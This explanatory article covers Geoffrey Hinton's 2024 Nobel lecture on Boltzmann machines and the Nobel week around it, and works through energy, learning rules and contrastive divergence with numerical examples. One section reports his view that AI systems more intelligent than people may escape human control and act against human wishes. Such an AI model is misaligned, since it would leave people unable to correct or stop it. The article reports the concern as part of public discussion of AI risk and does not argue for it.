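# Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel lecture and banquet speech of December 2024

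## Who is Geoffrey Hinton, and what did the Nobel week ask of him?

Geoffrey Hinton is a British and Canadian computer scientist, a psychologist by training, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with the physicist John Hopfield. The prize honoured their work on artificial neural networks, the technique behind most of today's artificial intelligence (AI). On 8 December 2024 Hinton gave his Nobel lecture, the public talk in which a laureate explains the prized work. He spoke about Boltzmann machines, a kind of neural network he and a colleague invented in the 1980s, and said nothing about danger. Two days later, at the banquet that follows the award ceremony, he had a few minutes for a speech of thanks and used most of them to warn that people will misuse AI and may lose control of it.

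### From psychology to Google

Hinton was born in London on 6 December 1947 into a family of scholars. The Canadian Encyclopedia lists among his ancestors George Boole, whose algebra is one of the foundations of modern computing, and his father was a noted entomologist. At Cambridge he tried subjects from physics to physiology, took a degree in experimental psychology in 1970, and then worked as a carpenter for a year. He received his doctorate in AI from the University of Edinburgh in 1978. His continuing interest in how the brain works connected these subjects. In an interview for the Nobel Prize website, *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he traced that interest to a school friend who told him, around 1965, that the brain might spread its memories over many neurons, much as a hologram spreads an image.

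Hinton then held research posts in San Diego and Cambridge. He taught at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh from 1982 to 1987, according to the Honda Foundation's *Curriculum Vitae of Dr. Geoffrey E. Hinton*. In those years he and Terrence Sejnowski, a former student of Hopfield's, devised the Boltzmann machine. In 1987 he moved to the University of Toronto, where he is now an emeritus professor. He was away from 1998 to 2001, setting up a computational neuroscience unit at University College London.

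For much of this time neural networks were unpopular. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), a popular account of the prize, describes how discouraging theoretical results at the end of the 1960s led many researchers to doubt that the networks would ever be useful, and how many lost interest again in the 1990s. Hinton was among those who carried on, and recognition came late. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who had also kept working on neural networks.

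Google hired him in 2013 by buying his small company, for $44 million according to Fortune (2023). He worked there half-time until 2023, according to his University of Toronto biography. The *New York Times* reported his departure on 1 May 2023, and Hinton corrected readers on Twitter the same day who took it as a protest against Google. He wrote that he had left so that he could "talk about the dangers of AI" without considering the effect on Google, and that the company had acted very responsibly (DW, *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*, 2023). In the *Times* interview he also voiced regret about his life's work. By the time he came to Stockholm, he had been warning the public about AI for 19 months without an employer to consider.

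The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which chooses the physics laureates, announced the prize on 8 October 2024 "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". According to the Academy's press release, *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024), Hopfield and Hinton shared the 11 million Swedish kronor equally. It credited Hopfield with a network that stores and restores patterns, and Hinton with a method, built on Hopfield's, that finds characteristic features in data by itself. The award's link to physics is the mathematics, which both men borrowed from the study of systems with many small interacting parts, such as magnets and gases. When the call reached Hinton in a Californian hotel room, he suspected a prank because, as he told the Nobel interviewer, "I don't do physics."

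### Neurons, weights and learning

In its popular account, the Academy compares an ordinary computer program to a recipe. Somebody writes down the steps, and the computer follows them. This works badly for tasks that nobody can break into steps, such as telling whether a photograph shows a cat. A neural network learns such tasks from examples.

The network consists of many simple units called neurons, after the cells in the brain. Each neuron holds a number, which in the simplest networks is 1 (on) or 0 (off). Each connection between neurons has a strength, called its weight. A neuron that is on pushes its neighbours towards on where the weight is positive and towards off where it is negative. Suppose a neuron has connections from three others, with weights of +2, +1 and −4. If only the first two are on, the total is +3 and the neuron turns on. If the third comes on as well, the total falls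 to −1 and the neuron turns off. Each neuron does very little, so what the network can do depends on how the neurons are connected and on the weights.

Learning means changing the weights. One of the oldest rules for this comes from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in the 1940s that the brain strengthens the connections between neurons that work together. In an artificial network, a training program can show the network an example, see which neurons are on at the same time, and slightly raise the weights between them. After a great many examples, the weights hold something like knowledge of the material, though nobody wrote it down. Networks have grown enormously since Hopfield's 1982 paper, which used 30 neurons, each joined to all the others by a total of 435 connections. The Academy compared this with the large language models of 2024, the programs behind chatbots, which can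 contain more than a trillion adjustable numbers.

Hinton said in the Nobel interview that people write the program that tells a neural network how to learn, but the finished system draws its structure from the data and is "not something that anybody programmed." No one can correct its behavior by editing a line of code, so he compares making it behave well to bringing up a child. One can reward and punish, and above all set a good example, which for a network means choosing the data it learns from.

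### Misuse and loss of control

In the same interview, Hinton sorted the dangers of AI into two groups, and this distinction makes his banquet speech much easier to follow. At an event shortly before the Nobel week, he expressed frustration with journalists who conflate different types of risk, according to the event's host, AI Sweden (2024), the Swedish national centre for applied AI.

Misuse is harm that people do with AI while, as Hinton put it, "People are still in charge". His examples were fake videos that corrupt elections, more convincing fraudulent emails, and the design of new viruses. He also included lost jobs, a widening gap between rich and poor, and biased decisions, for instance about parole. Bias worried him less than it worries others, because one can freeze a network's weights and measure its bias, which is harder to do with a human official. His other name for the group,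 "short-term risks", fits better than "misuse", since an employer who replaces staff with software need not intend any harm.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop them, which can happen without anyone misusing the systems. Hinton starts from the premise that researchers are building systems more intelligent than themselves. He says that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones, and that the only good example he knows is a baby controlling its mother, which took a lot of evolution to bring about. He does not claim to know the outcome, and he thinks it is equally "crazy" to be sure that all will be well or that AI will take over.

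The two dangers, misuse and loss of control, call for different remedies. People can try to prevent misuse by restricting who gets a tool, so Hinton objects to companies publishing the weights of large models, because anybody can then retrain them for another purpose. He had no such measure to propose for loss of control, and asked for basic research into whether people can stay in charge of something more intelligent than they are.

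### The week in Stockholm

The official Nobel Week ran from 6 to 12 December, but Hinton's engagements began earlier. The table is based on AI Sweden's report, the Nobel Foundation's press guide *Nobel Week Stockholm 2024* (2024), and the University of Toronto's picture diary *In photos*.

| Date (2024) | Appearance | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| 4 December | Conversation on stage at AI Sweden's event | Invited decision-makers and AI scientists |
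| About 5 December | Panel on AI and the future of humanity, Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences | Not stated |
| 6 December | Visit to the Nobel Prize Museum; recorded interview for the Nobel website | Fellow laureates; online viewers |
| 7 December, 09:30 | Press conference with the laureates in physics, chemistry and economics, Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences | Journalists |
| 8 December, 09:00–10:20 | Nobel lectures in physics, Stockholm University | The public, on registration; live stream |
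| 9 December | Recording of the television discussion *Nobel Minds*, Royal Palace | Invited guests; Swedish television on 12 December |
| 10 December, 16:00 | Award ceremony, Stockholm Concert Hall | About 1,560 guests; live television |
| 10 December, 19:00 | Banquet, Stockholm City Hall | About 1,250 guests; live television |

The university's diary has Hinton arriving in Stockholm on 5 December, a day after the AI Sweden event. AI Sweden does not name the city, so the two accounts conflict only if the event took place in Stockholm. The press conference was certainly on Saturday 7 December, as the Foundation's separate press schedule, *Programme for Nobel Week 2024* (2024), also gives that date.

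At the museum, on his 77th birthday, Hinton signed the underside of a chair, as laureates do, and donated an early Boltzmann machine, a chip about the size of a postage stamp. In an interview recorded that day, two days before the lecture, he gave a long answer about risk. At AI Sweden's event he had already argued that governments must press the largest AI companies to invest more in safety. He had therefore talked about the dangers of AI at least twice in the days before the lecture, and he left them out of the lecture itself before returning to them at the banquet.

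### What a laureate has to do

The lecture is the only public duty in the statutes of the Nobel Foundation. Paragraph 9 obliges each prizewinner, "whenever this is possible", to lecture on "a subject relevant to the work for which the prize has been awarded". The lecture may take place before the prize day, 10 December, or up to six months after it. The paragraph sets no length or level of difficulty, and it does not forbid a laureate to talk about the consequences of the work.

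"Relevant to the work" is a loose condition, and a talk on how neural networks may affect society would arguably have met it. The guide for journalists more narrowly describes a lecture "regarding the discovery or achievements" that earned the prize, which seems closer to what laureates in the sciences do. The rule was the same a year later, and the three physics laureates of 2025 announced talks on superconducting circuits and quantum phenomena, the subject of their prize, according to *Nobel Week Stockholm 2025* (2025).

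Laureates who share a prize each give a lecture. Hopfield and Hinton had 80 minutes between them, including introductions, so neither can have planned for much more than half an hour. The three laureates of 2025 had about the same time each, with 115 minutes in total. Hopfield spoke first, as Kalvapalle (2024) reported for the University of Toronto. Kalvapalle places the lecture at the Swedish Academy, but the official programme lists it in the Aula Magna, Stockholm University's main auditorium. Admission was free and anyone could register, so the audience was not a specialist one. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Hinton began by promising to explain a complicated technical idea "without using any equations".

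Laureates do not speak at the award ceremony. A member of the prize committee or another expert presents the work, and the King of Sweden hands over the medal and diploma. The *Preliminary schedule for the 2024 Nobel Prize award ceremony* (2024) allots seven minutes to the physics prize. The "acceptance speech" that many articles attribute to Hinton is therefore the one he gave at the banquet that evening.

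The banquet speech is customary, and the statutes contain no rule about it. Only one laureate speaks for each prize, however many share it. The guide for journalists, dated 5 December, named Hinton as the speaker for physics, so he had the task before he gave his lecture. The speakers follow the order of the prizes in Alfred Nobel's will, which lists physics first. Hinton therefore spoke first, followed by the biochemist David Baker, the geneticist Gary Ruvkun, the novelist Han Kang and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

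Hinton's banquet speech had to suit guests who had not come to hear about neural networks. The Swedish royal family attends the banquet, and the Foundation had invited the prime minister, several other ministers and the ambassadors of the laureates' countries. Guests began to take their seats at 18:15, and the speeches were due at 22:35, after coffee and three courses with music and dancing in between. Guests were due to leave the table at about 23:00, which left 25 minutes for five speakers and the toastmaster, or at most five minutes per speaker. The speeches are usually light in tone. *A witty two minutes* (2025), in the Nobel Prize staff's newsletter Nobel Prize Monthly, recalls that the economist Robert Mundell turned his into a song. The official video of Hinton's *Banquet speech* (2024) runs for 3 minutes and 22 seconds.

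Hinton's warning at the banquet was also easier to quote than his lecture. The Foundation promised to post the text of the banquet speeches on its website the same evening. It streamed all the lectures live but promised immediate texts only for those in literature and peace, so a reporter who wanted to quote Hinton's lecture had to watch the video.

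## What did the lecture explain about Boltzmann machines?

Hinton's lecture explained how a network of on-off neurons can learn, from images alone, to represent the things in the world that caused those images. He started from Hopfield's network, made its neurons noisy, and presented a learning rule that he and Terrence Sejnowski had found in 1983. He left out only a few equations, which can be checked by hand on a network of three neurons.

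### Hopfield's network and its energy

In the slides for the lecture, *Boltzmann Machines* (2024), Hinton uses on-off neurons with symmetric connections, which means that the weight between two neurons is the same in both directions. Every on-off pattern of the whole network has a "goodness", which is the sum of the weights between all pairs of neurons that are both on. The energy of the pattern is its goodness with the sign reversed, so low energy is good:

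E = −Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

Here sᵢ is the state of neuron i, wᵢⱼ is the weight between neurons i and j, and the sum includes each pair once. The product sᵢsⱼ is 1 if both neurons are on and 0 otherwise, so only pairs of active neurons contribute.

Hinton's example was a network of five neurons. When one group of three neurons is on, the weights between them are 3, 2 and −1, and the energy is −4. When the triangle of neurons on the right is on instead, the weights are 3, 3 and −1, and the energy is −5, which is better. In this second triangle, one neuron, A, has a weight of 3 to each of the other two, B and C, and the weight between B and C is −1.

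A neuron turns on if its total input from the neurons that are on is positive, and off if it is negative. Suppose that only A is on, so the energy is 0. B receives an input of 3 and turns on, which lowers the energy to −3. C then receives 3 from A and −1 from B, a total of 2, and also turns on, which lowers the energy to −5. Now A receives 6, and B and C receive 2 each, so all three stay on. Hinton calls such a pattern an energy minimum, because no neuron can lower the energy by switching.

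The rule always leads downhill because a neuron's total input is exactly the difference that the neuron makes to the energy of the whole network:

E(with k off) − E(with k on) = Σ wₖᵢ sᵢ

The two patterns differ only in the pairs that include neuron k, and k adds up the weights of those same pairs. The weights must be symmetric because, if they differed in the two directions, the input a neuron receives would not measure its effect on the others. Since every switch lowers the energy and the number of patterns is finite (eight for the triangle), the network must eventually stop changing.

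In the original papers, each neuron also has a threshold that its input has to exceed. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, treat the threshold as one more weight, on a connection from an imaginary neuron that is always on. Leaving thresholds out of the lecture therefore simplified the explanation without changing the principle.

In 1982, Hopfield proposed using the energy minima as memories. *Discoveries behind AI* (2024), a lesson for schools from the Nobel Prize organisation, compares training to shaping a landscape in which each stored pattern becomes a valley. A damaged version of the pattern starts on the slope, and the update rule takes it down to the bottom. If "all on" is the triangle's memory, a cue with A and B on is enough to recover it, because C receives an input of 2 and turns on. A larger network can have many minima, and which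 one it reaches depends on the starting pattern and sometimes on the order in which the neurons update.

### From memories to interpretations

Hinton and Sejnowski wanted to use the network to interpret images instead. They divided the neurons into visible ones, which hold an image, and hidden ones, which hold an interpretation of it. The network's energy then measures how bad the interpretation is. Ackley and colleagues describe each neuron as a hypothesis that the network accepts when the neuron is on. A positive weight means that two hypotheses support each other, and a negative weight means that they tend to exclude each other. These constraints are weak, meaning that an interpretation can break one, but doing so raises the energy. Weak constraints suit vision because even the best interpretation of an image often breaks some rule about what the world is usually like.

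The lecture's example was the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that people can see with either of two faces in front. Hinton asked the audience to imagine looking through a window and drawing on the glass the edges of the objects outside. A line on the glass fixes the direction of each end of the edge but not its distance, so many different edges in the world would produce the same line. If the objects are opaque, only one of these edges can be visible at a time. Hinton described the problem of vision as working backwards from the line to the edge that is really there.

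He then sketched a network that could do this. It has one neuron for every possible line in the picture and one for every possible edge in three dimensions. Each line neuron has positive connections to the neurons for all the edges that could have caused the line. Those edge neurons have negative connections to one another, since only one edge can be right. The neurons for two edges that meet at the same depth have a positive connection, and a stronger one if the edges meet at a right angle, because people tend to see right angles where they can. If the weights are about right, the network should have two low-energy patterns for the Necker cube, one for each way of seeing it.

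This thought experiment dates from the beginning of the method. Hinton and Sejnowski (1983) opened *Analyzing Cooperative Computation* with the same problem, and credited earlier models of this kind to the psychologist Fred Attneave and to Hinton's own doctoral work. They set aside which assumptions people make about edges and asked how a network could find the interpretation that best fits a large set of assumptions, some of which conflict. In the lecture, Hinton added the question of where the weights come from. He had talked as though he would put them all in by hand, but he wanted a network that finds them itself.

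### Noisy neurons

A network that only moves downhill in energy stays in the first minimum it reaches. Ackley and colleagues point out that this is no problem for a memory, since the minimum nearest to the cue is the one to recall. But when the network is searching for an interpretation, the first minimum may be a poor one, and reaching a better one may require moving uphill.

Hinton and Sejnowski's answer was to make the neurons' decisions partly random. A neuron with total input z turns on with probability

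p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and T is a positive number that acts like a temperature. Mathematicians call this the logistic function. At a temperature of 1, a neuron with an input of 6 turns on with a probability of 0.998. The probability is 0.88 for an input of 2, exactly one half for 0 and 0.27 for −1. The neuron is still either on or off, with nothing in between. If all three neurons of the triangle are on and it is B's turn to update, B turns off 12 times in 100, and the energy goes up from −5 to −3.

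The idea came from physics, where a particle with two energy states follows the same rule when in contact with a large body at a fixed temperature. The physicist Nicholas Metropolis and his colleagues had used a closely related method to simulate such systems in 1953. At a very high temperature, each neuron is about equally likely to be on or off. As the temperature approaches zero, the noise disappears and the network behaves like Hopfield's. Starting hot and cooling gradually often helps the network find a good region first and then a good pattern within it. Ackley and colleagues expected gradual cooling to fail where the best pattern lies in a deep, narrow minimum far from other good patterns.

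The noise also lets a neuron represent how probable a hypothesis is. In *Optimal Perceptual Inference* (1983), a computer vision conference paper, Hinton and Sejnowski proposed that the neuron for a hypothesis with a probability of two thirds should be on two thirds of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, has the same logistic form as the neuron's rule. The threshold corresponds to the hypothesis's probability before the evidence, and a weight corresponds to the evidence from another hypothesis. This extends easily to many independent pieces of evidence. For pieces that depend on one another, Hinton and Sejnowski could only look for the weights that give the best overall approximation, which was another reason to have the network learn them.

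### Thermal equilibrium

A noisy network never comes to rest, so it is not obvious what it means for it to settle. Hinton's slides warn that thermal equilibrium, the answer from physics, is a difficult concept. The patterns go on changing for ever, and what settles is the probability of finding the network in each of them. Whatever pattern the network started from, the probabilities approach the Boltzmann distribution, named after the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann:

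P(pattern) = exp(−E/T) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(−E/T) over all possible patterns, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The triangle has eight patterns, and at a temperature of 1 the calculation looks like this:

| Neurons on | Energy E | exp(−E) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 | 0.005 |
| A | 0 | 1.0 | 0.005 |
| B | 0 | 1.0 | 0.005 |
| C | 0 | 1.0 | 0.005 |
| A and B | −3 | 20.1 | 0.104 |
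| A and C | −3 | 20.1 | 0.104 |
| B and C | +1 | 0.4 | 0.002 |
| A, B and C | −5 | 148.4 | 0.769 |
| All eight patterns | | Z = 193.0 | 1 |

The best pattern therefore has a probability of 148.4/193.0, or about 0.77, so the network is in some other pattern almost a quarter of the time. The best pattern's probability would rise to 0.96 at a temperature of 0.5 and fall to 0.18 at a temperature of 10, which is not much more than the one in eight it would have if all eight patterns were equally likely.

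To make this easier to picture, Hinton used a physicists' trick and asked his listeners to imagine "gazillions" of identical networks, each making its own random decisions. The probability of a pattern is then the fraction of networks that are in it. In a million copies of the triangle at equilibrium, about 769,000 have all three neurons on, and about 104,000 have only A and B on. Neuron C has an input of 2 in both groups. If C updates once in every copy, it turns off in 12% of the first group, or about 91,700 copies, and turns on in 88% of the second, also about 91,700. More than 180,000 networks have changed their pattern, but the fraction in each pattern is the same as before.

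Physicists call this detailed balance. It holds for any two patterns that differ in one neuron because, under the logistic rule, that neuron's probability of turning on divided by its probability of turning off is exp(z/T). In the Boltzmann distribution, the probability of the pattern with the neuron on divided by that of the pattern with it off is also exp(z/T).

At equilibrium, the network shows one interpretation of the Necker cube for a while and occasionally flips to the other. Hinton and Sejnowski saw this as an advantage over earlier methods, in which each neuron held a number between 0 and 1. Those methods would give every edge in both interpretations a value of 0.5 and lose the information about which edges belong together. A noisy network sometimes settles on an interpretation that is not the most probable. Hinton and Sejnowski argued in *Optimal Perceptual Inference* that this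 should rarely matter in a natural scene, where so many clues support the correct interpretation that it is far more probable than any other. Their argument was about large systems, and they offered no experiment to support it.

### Learning while awake and asleep

The same network can also produce images. All the neurons update, with no image held on the visible ones, until the network is close to thermal equilibrium. The visible neurons then show an image. Hinton calls this letting the network dream. The aim of learning is to make the dreamed images resemble the images the network is trained on. Hinton argued that if learning succeeds, the hidden neurons will represent the causes of the images well, such as the edges that produce the lines.

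Hidden neurons are essential because weights between visible neurons can capture only how pairs of pixels go together. Ackley and colleagues give the example of three visible neurons of which an even number must be on, so either none are on or one of the three possible pairs is. If these four patterns are equally common, each neuron is on half the time and each pair is on together a quarter of the time. Three independent coin tosses would give the same figures, so a network without hidden neurons could not learn the rule.

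Hinton's slides describe what he and Sejnowski tried next as "an outrageously optimistic approach". They would start with many hidden neurons and random weights, show the network a very large number of images, and hope that it would work out how to use the hidden neurons. The learning procedure has two phases:

- In the wake phase, an image stays fixed on the visible neurons while the hidden neurons update until they reach thermal equilibrium. The procedure then adds a small amount to the weight between every two connected neurons that are both on.
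- In the sleep phase, all the neurons update freely until they reach thermal equilibrium. The procedure then subtracts a small amount from the weight between every two connected neurons that are both on.

The wake phase is close to Hebb's rule, and by itself it would only increase the weights. The sleep phase corrects this by raising the energy of the patterns that the network generates. Once these patterns match the data, the increases and decreases cancel on average and the weights stop drifting.

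The rule was new in 1983. The version in *Analyzing Cooperative Computation* still needed an evaluator that had the desired probability of each pattern of the whole network, so somebody had to decide beforehand what the hidden neurons should represent. *Optimal Perceptual Inference*, from the same year, removed that requirement by having the network learn from the images alone, so that the learning determines what the hidden neurons represent.

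### Where the rule comes from

Adding and subtracting small amounts looks like a rule of thumb, but it follows exactly from a standard goal in statistics, which is to make the observed data as probable as possible. Hinton (2007), in a summary that is also called *Boltzmann Machines*, gives the short version of the argument. Write v for a pattern of the visible neurons and h for a pattern of the hidden ones, and set the temperature to 1. The probability that the network will dream the image v is the sum over everything the hidden neurons might be doing at the time:

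P(v) = Σₕ exp(−E(v,h)) / Z

It is easier to work with the logarithm, the log-likelihood, which is largest where the probability is largest:

log P(v) = log Σₕ exp(−E(v,h)) − log Z

Now change one weight, wᵢⱼ, by a very small amount. The weight appears in the energy only in the term −wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, so −E changes at the rate sᵢsⱼ, which is 1 if both neurons are on and 0 if not. In the first part of the formula, each hidden pattern contributes its value of sᵢsⱼ in proportion to its probability given the image. The result is the average of sᵢsⱼ with the image held fixed, or in other words how often the two neurons are on together in the wake phase. The second part, log Z, works in the same way, except that the sum covers all patterns of all neurons, so the result is how often the two neurons are on together in the sleep phase. Hence

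∂ log P(v) / ∂wᵢⱼ = ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩data − ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩model

where the angle brackets stand for averages at equilibrium. To increase the log-likelihood as steeply as possible, one changes every weight in proportion to this difference, averaged over the images:

Δwᵢⱼ = ε (⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩data − ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩model)

The small number ε sets the size of the step. Ackley and colleagues reached the same rule from another direction. They defined a distance G between the probabilities of images in the world and in the network's dreams,

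G = Σ P(v) log [P(v) / P′(v)]

where P is the probability in the world and P′ the probability in the dreams. G is zero only if the two agree for every image, and making G smaller is equivalent to making the data more probable.

The derivation shows which way is uphill from the present weights, but it does not guarantee that the network will find the best ones. Without hidden neurons there is only one peak, so small steps will reach it. With hidden neurons there can be several, since the network can use them in different ways, and it may have to get worse before it can get better. A perfect match is usually impossible anyway. A network with 20 visible and 20 hidden neurons has at most 780 weights and 40 thresholds, while 20 pixels can form more than a million different images. The network can do well only if the images have some regularity that the hidden neurons can exploit.

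### One step of learning in the triangle

Suppose a tiny image has two pixels, A and B, and the network has a hidden neuron, C. The only training image has A on and B off. At the start, the network generates this image with probability (1 + 20.1)/193.0, or 0.109. The numerator adds the two patterns that produce the image, A alone and A with C. Most of the time, the network generates an image with both pixels on.

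In the wake phase A stays on and B stays off. C receives an input of 3 and is on with a probability of 0.953. In the sleep phase, the frequencies come from the table of eight patterns. A and B, for example, are on together in the pattern with all three neurons on and in the pattern "A and B", which gives 0.769 + 0.104 = 0.873. With ε set to 0.1, one step of learning changes the weights as follows:

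| Connection | On together, awake | On together, asleep | Change in weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0 | 0.873 | −0.087 | 2.913 |
| A–C | 0.953 | 0.873 | +0.008 | 3.008 |
| B–C | 0 | 0.771 | −0.077 | −1.077 |

The energy of the pattern with all three neurons on rises from −5 to −4.84, and the probability of dreaming the training image rises from 0.109 to 0.125. With further steps, the weight between A and B keeps falling until it is negative, the hidden neuron comes to excite A and inhibit B, and the network eventually dreams almost nothing but the training image.

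A Boltzmann machine gives a pattern a probability of exactly zero only if the pattern's energy is infinite, so training it to rule out a pattern completely would make the weights grow without end, without ever reaching zero. Ackley and colleagues dealt with this problem by occasionally flipping a pixel in the training data, so that no image was strictly impossible. They wrote that the trick worked quite well but did not entirely satisfy them.

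### The first experiments

Their test was a small communication problem. Two groups of visible neurons have no direct connection to each other, and in each group exactly one neuron is on at a time, always the corresponding one in both. Information about which neuron is on can pass between the groups only through a few hidden neurons. With four neurons in each group and two hidden neurons, the hidden neurons have just four possible patterns, one for each case. The network has to learn a code that both groups share. All the weights started at zero, so nothing in the network favoured any particular code.

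| Neurons in each group | Hidden neurons | Runs | Outcome | Median number of learning cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 250 | Four different codes in every run | 110 |
| 4 | 3 | 200 | Four well-spaced codes in every run | 270 |
| 8 | 3 | 20 | All eight codes in 16 runs, seven codes in 4 | 1,570 |

In the smallest network, learning went through three stages. First, the weights within each group became negative, because only one neuron in a group is ever on. Then the hidden neurons developed connections to both groups, but some codes were used twice and others not at all. The last stage, usually the longest, removed the duplicate codes. Two neurons with the same code tended to come on together in the dreams but not in the data, so the rule made the weight between them more negative, which made their codes diverge.

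When the network had one more hidden neuron than it needed, it went on to learn codes that differed in at least two places, which made them less likely to be confused. A larger network, with 40 neurons in each group and 10 hidden ones, eventually gave the right answer 98.6% of the time. Ackley and colleagues chose these toy problems because they knew what a good solution would look like. The experiments did show that hidden neurons could acquire a useful meaning without anybody assigning it to them. Many AI researchers believed at the time that no general method could do this.

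### Why the rule was a surprise

That belief came from the problem of credit assignment. When a network with hidden neurons makes a mistake, any of its many weights might be at fault, and the right value for each weight depends on all the others. Every weight therefore seems to need information from the entire network.

Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks today, provides that information explicitly. Signals run forward through layers of neurons to produce an output. Error signals then run backwards through the same layers to show how much each weight contributed to the error. Hinton explained in the lecture that the forward signals are the neurons' activities, while the backward signals are sensitivities, a different kind of quantity. He finds it implausible that the brain has a second system for sending sensitivities backwards.

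A Boltzmann machine doesn't need a backward pass. Changing a weight requires knowing only how often its two neurons are on together in the wake phase and in the sleep phase, and both frequencies can be measured locally. The neurons follow the same rule in both phases. These frequencies also carry information about distant weights, because as the network settles, every weight affects how often any two neurons are on together. In the triangle, A and B are on together with a probability of 0.873. If the weight between A and C were 0 instead of 3, that probability would be 0.837, even with the weight between A and B unchanged. In the abstract for a later talk to the American Physical Society, Hinton calls the method a proof of principle that networks with hidden neurons can learn from local information alone.

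Hinton said that he and Sejnowski had been completely convinced that this was how the brain works. They had expected to win the Nobel Prize in physiology or medicine for it, and had never imagined that they might win the physics prize if they were wrong. In *Analyzing Cooperative Computation* they were more careful, writing that their model was not a realistic account of the cerebral cortex and fell far short of explaining the known facts about it. One difficulty was that real neurons probably do not have symmetric connections, but they thought a network without exact symmetry might still behave in nearly the same way if each neuron had many inputs. In the abstract for a talk at the Perimeter Institute in April 2025, Hinton wrote only that the approach seemed much more plausible than backpropagation "for a while". Even so, he ended the Nobel lecture by saying he was optimistic that the brain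 would turn out to use sleep for unlearning.

### Why the method was too slow

Hinton and Sejnowski knew from the beginning that speed might be a problem. They wrote in *Optimal Perceptual Inference* that they had ignored the difficult question of how long a network takes to reach equilibrium, and that the efficiency of the whole method depended on the answer. Two years later, Ackley and colleagues called the learning algorithm very slow.

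Part of the trouble is that the network has to settle so many times. In the smallest communication problem, it settled eight times with data on the visible neurons and eight times without in each learning cycle. A typical run of 110 cycles therefore took 1,760 settlings to learn four codes, and the slowest run, at 1,810 cycles, took almost 29,000. A real collection of images has many thousands of examples, and the hidden neurons have to settle again for each one.

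The network also takes longer to settle each time as it learns, because learning makes the weights larger. When all three neurons of the triangle are on, A has an input of 6 and turns off about once in 400 updates. If all the weights were three times as large, its input would be 18, and A would turn off about once in 66 million updates. A large network with large weights can therefore stay in one low-energy region for a very long time before it finds another that is just as good. The problem is worst in the sleep phase, as Hinton explained in 2007, because a network without an image to constrain it usually has many such regions to visit.

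The learning signal is noisy even when the network has reached equilibrium, because the rule depends on the difference between two estimates. In the triangle's learning step, the weight between A and C should change in proportion to 0.953 − 0.873, or about 0.08. With 100 independent samples from each phase, the typical error in that difference would be 0.04, half the difference itself. Halving the error would take four times as many samples.

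Hinton's slide comparing Boltzmann machines with backpropagation ends with the remark that they "are too slow". Seventeen years after the original discovery, he found that removing the connections among the hidden neurons makes the wake phase much faster, because those neurons can then reach equilibrium in a single step.

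## How did a method that was too slow lead to modern deep learning?

Hinton's remedy, the restricted Boltzmann machine, has connections only between visible and hidden neurons, and none within either group. With an image on the visible neurons, hidden neuron j receives input only from the pixels. It turns on with probability

p(hⱼ = 1) = σ(bⱼ + Σ vᵢ wᵢⱼ)

Here σ is the logistic function, vᵢ is the state of pixel i, and bⱼ is the neuron's bias, a constant input that acts as a threshold. The hidden neurons don't affect one another, so updating them all once is enough to reach equilibrium.

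The drawback of this restriction is that hidden neurons cannot inhibit one another directly, the way the edge neurons in the Necker cube example do. They can still impose many separate constraints on an image. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, compared them to experts whose probabilities the network multiplies together. In a picture of a digit, one expert might constrain the overall shape and others the strokes in small patches. An image that badly violates any one constraint then gets a low probability.

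### One reconstruction in place of a long dream

The sleep phase was still slow, because the program has to update all the hidden neurons, then all the visible ones, and repeat this a great many times. Hinton's shortcut, contrastive divergence, stops almost immediately:

1. Put a training image on the visible neurons.
2. Update all the hidden neurons at once, and record which visible and hidden neurons are on together.
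3. Update all the visible neurons from the hidden ones. The result is a "reconstruction" of the image.
4. Update the hidden neurons once more, and record again which pairs are on together.
5. Change each weight in proportion to the first record minus the second.

In symbols, the reconstruction takes the place of the dream in the original learning rule:

Δwᵢⱼ = ε (⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩reconstruction)

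Removing the connection between pixels A and B in the triangle network leaves the hidden neuron C with a weight of 3 to A and −1 to B. The training image again has A on and B off.

| Connection | On together, image | On together, reconstruction | On together, full sleep phase | Shortcut's signal | Exact signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–C | 0.953 | 0.869 | 0.837 | +0.084 | +0.116 |
| B–C | 0 | 0.232 | 0.236 | −0.232 | −0.236 |

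The shortcut moves both weights in the right direction. It is almost exact for B–C and more than a quarter too small for A–C.

Hinton did not present the method as just a truncated version of the old one. He gave it a goal of its own, the difference between two distances:

CD = G(data, dreams) − G(reconstructions, dreams)

G is the distance that the original learning rule reduces. One round of updates brings the network's patterns closer to its dreams, so the second distance is never larger than the first. The two are equal only if the network already models the data perfectly. Learning therefore reduces the network's tendency to drift from the data during the first round of updates.

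The five steps do not exactly follow the slope of this quantity either, because Hinton left out the effect that changing the weights has on the reconstructions. He tested how much this mattered on 100,000 small random networks, each with eight visible and four hidden neurons, and found that a step of learning almost always reduced CD. In another 1,000 networks, the log-likelihood of the data, which the original rule increases, fell in only two.

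In *On Contrastive Divergence Learning*, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton compared the shortcut with exact learning in networks small enough to calculate both. The two methods end at different weights for almost any data, but the difference is usually tiny. In 10,000 random cases with two visible neurons and no hidden ones, it was almost always less than 5% of the error that remained after exact learning. The difference was largest for data in which many possible patterns rarely occur, as is often the case with real data. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton suggested using the shortcut for most of the training and finishing with a short run of the exact method.

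Hinton (2010) conceded in *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines* that contrastive divergence only crudely approximates the slope of the log-likelihood. Two of his students, Ilya Sutskever and Tijmen Tieleman, had shown that it does not follow the slope of any function, and the justification for using it was that it worked.

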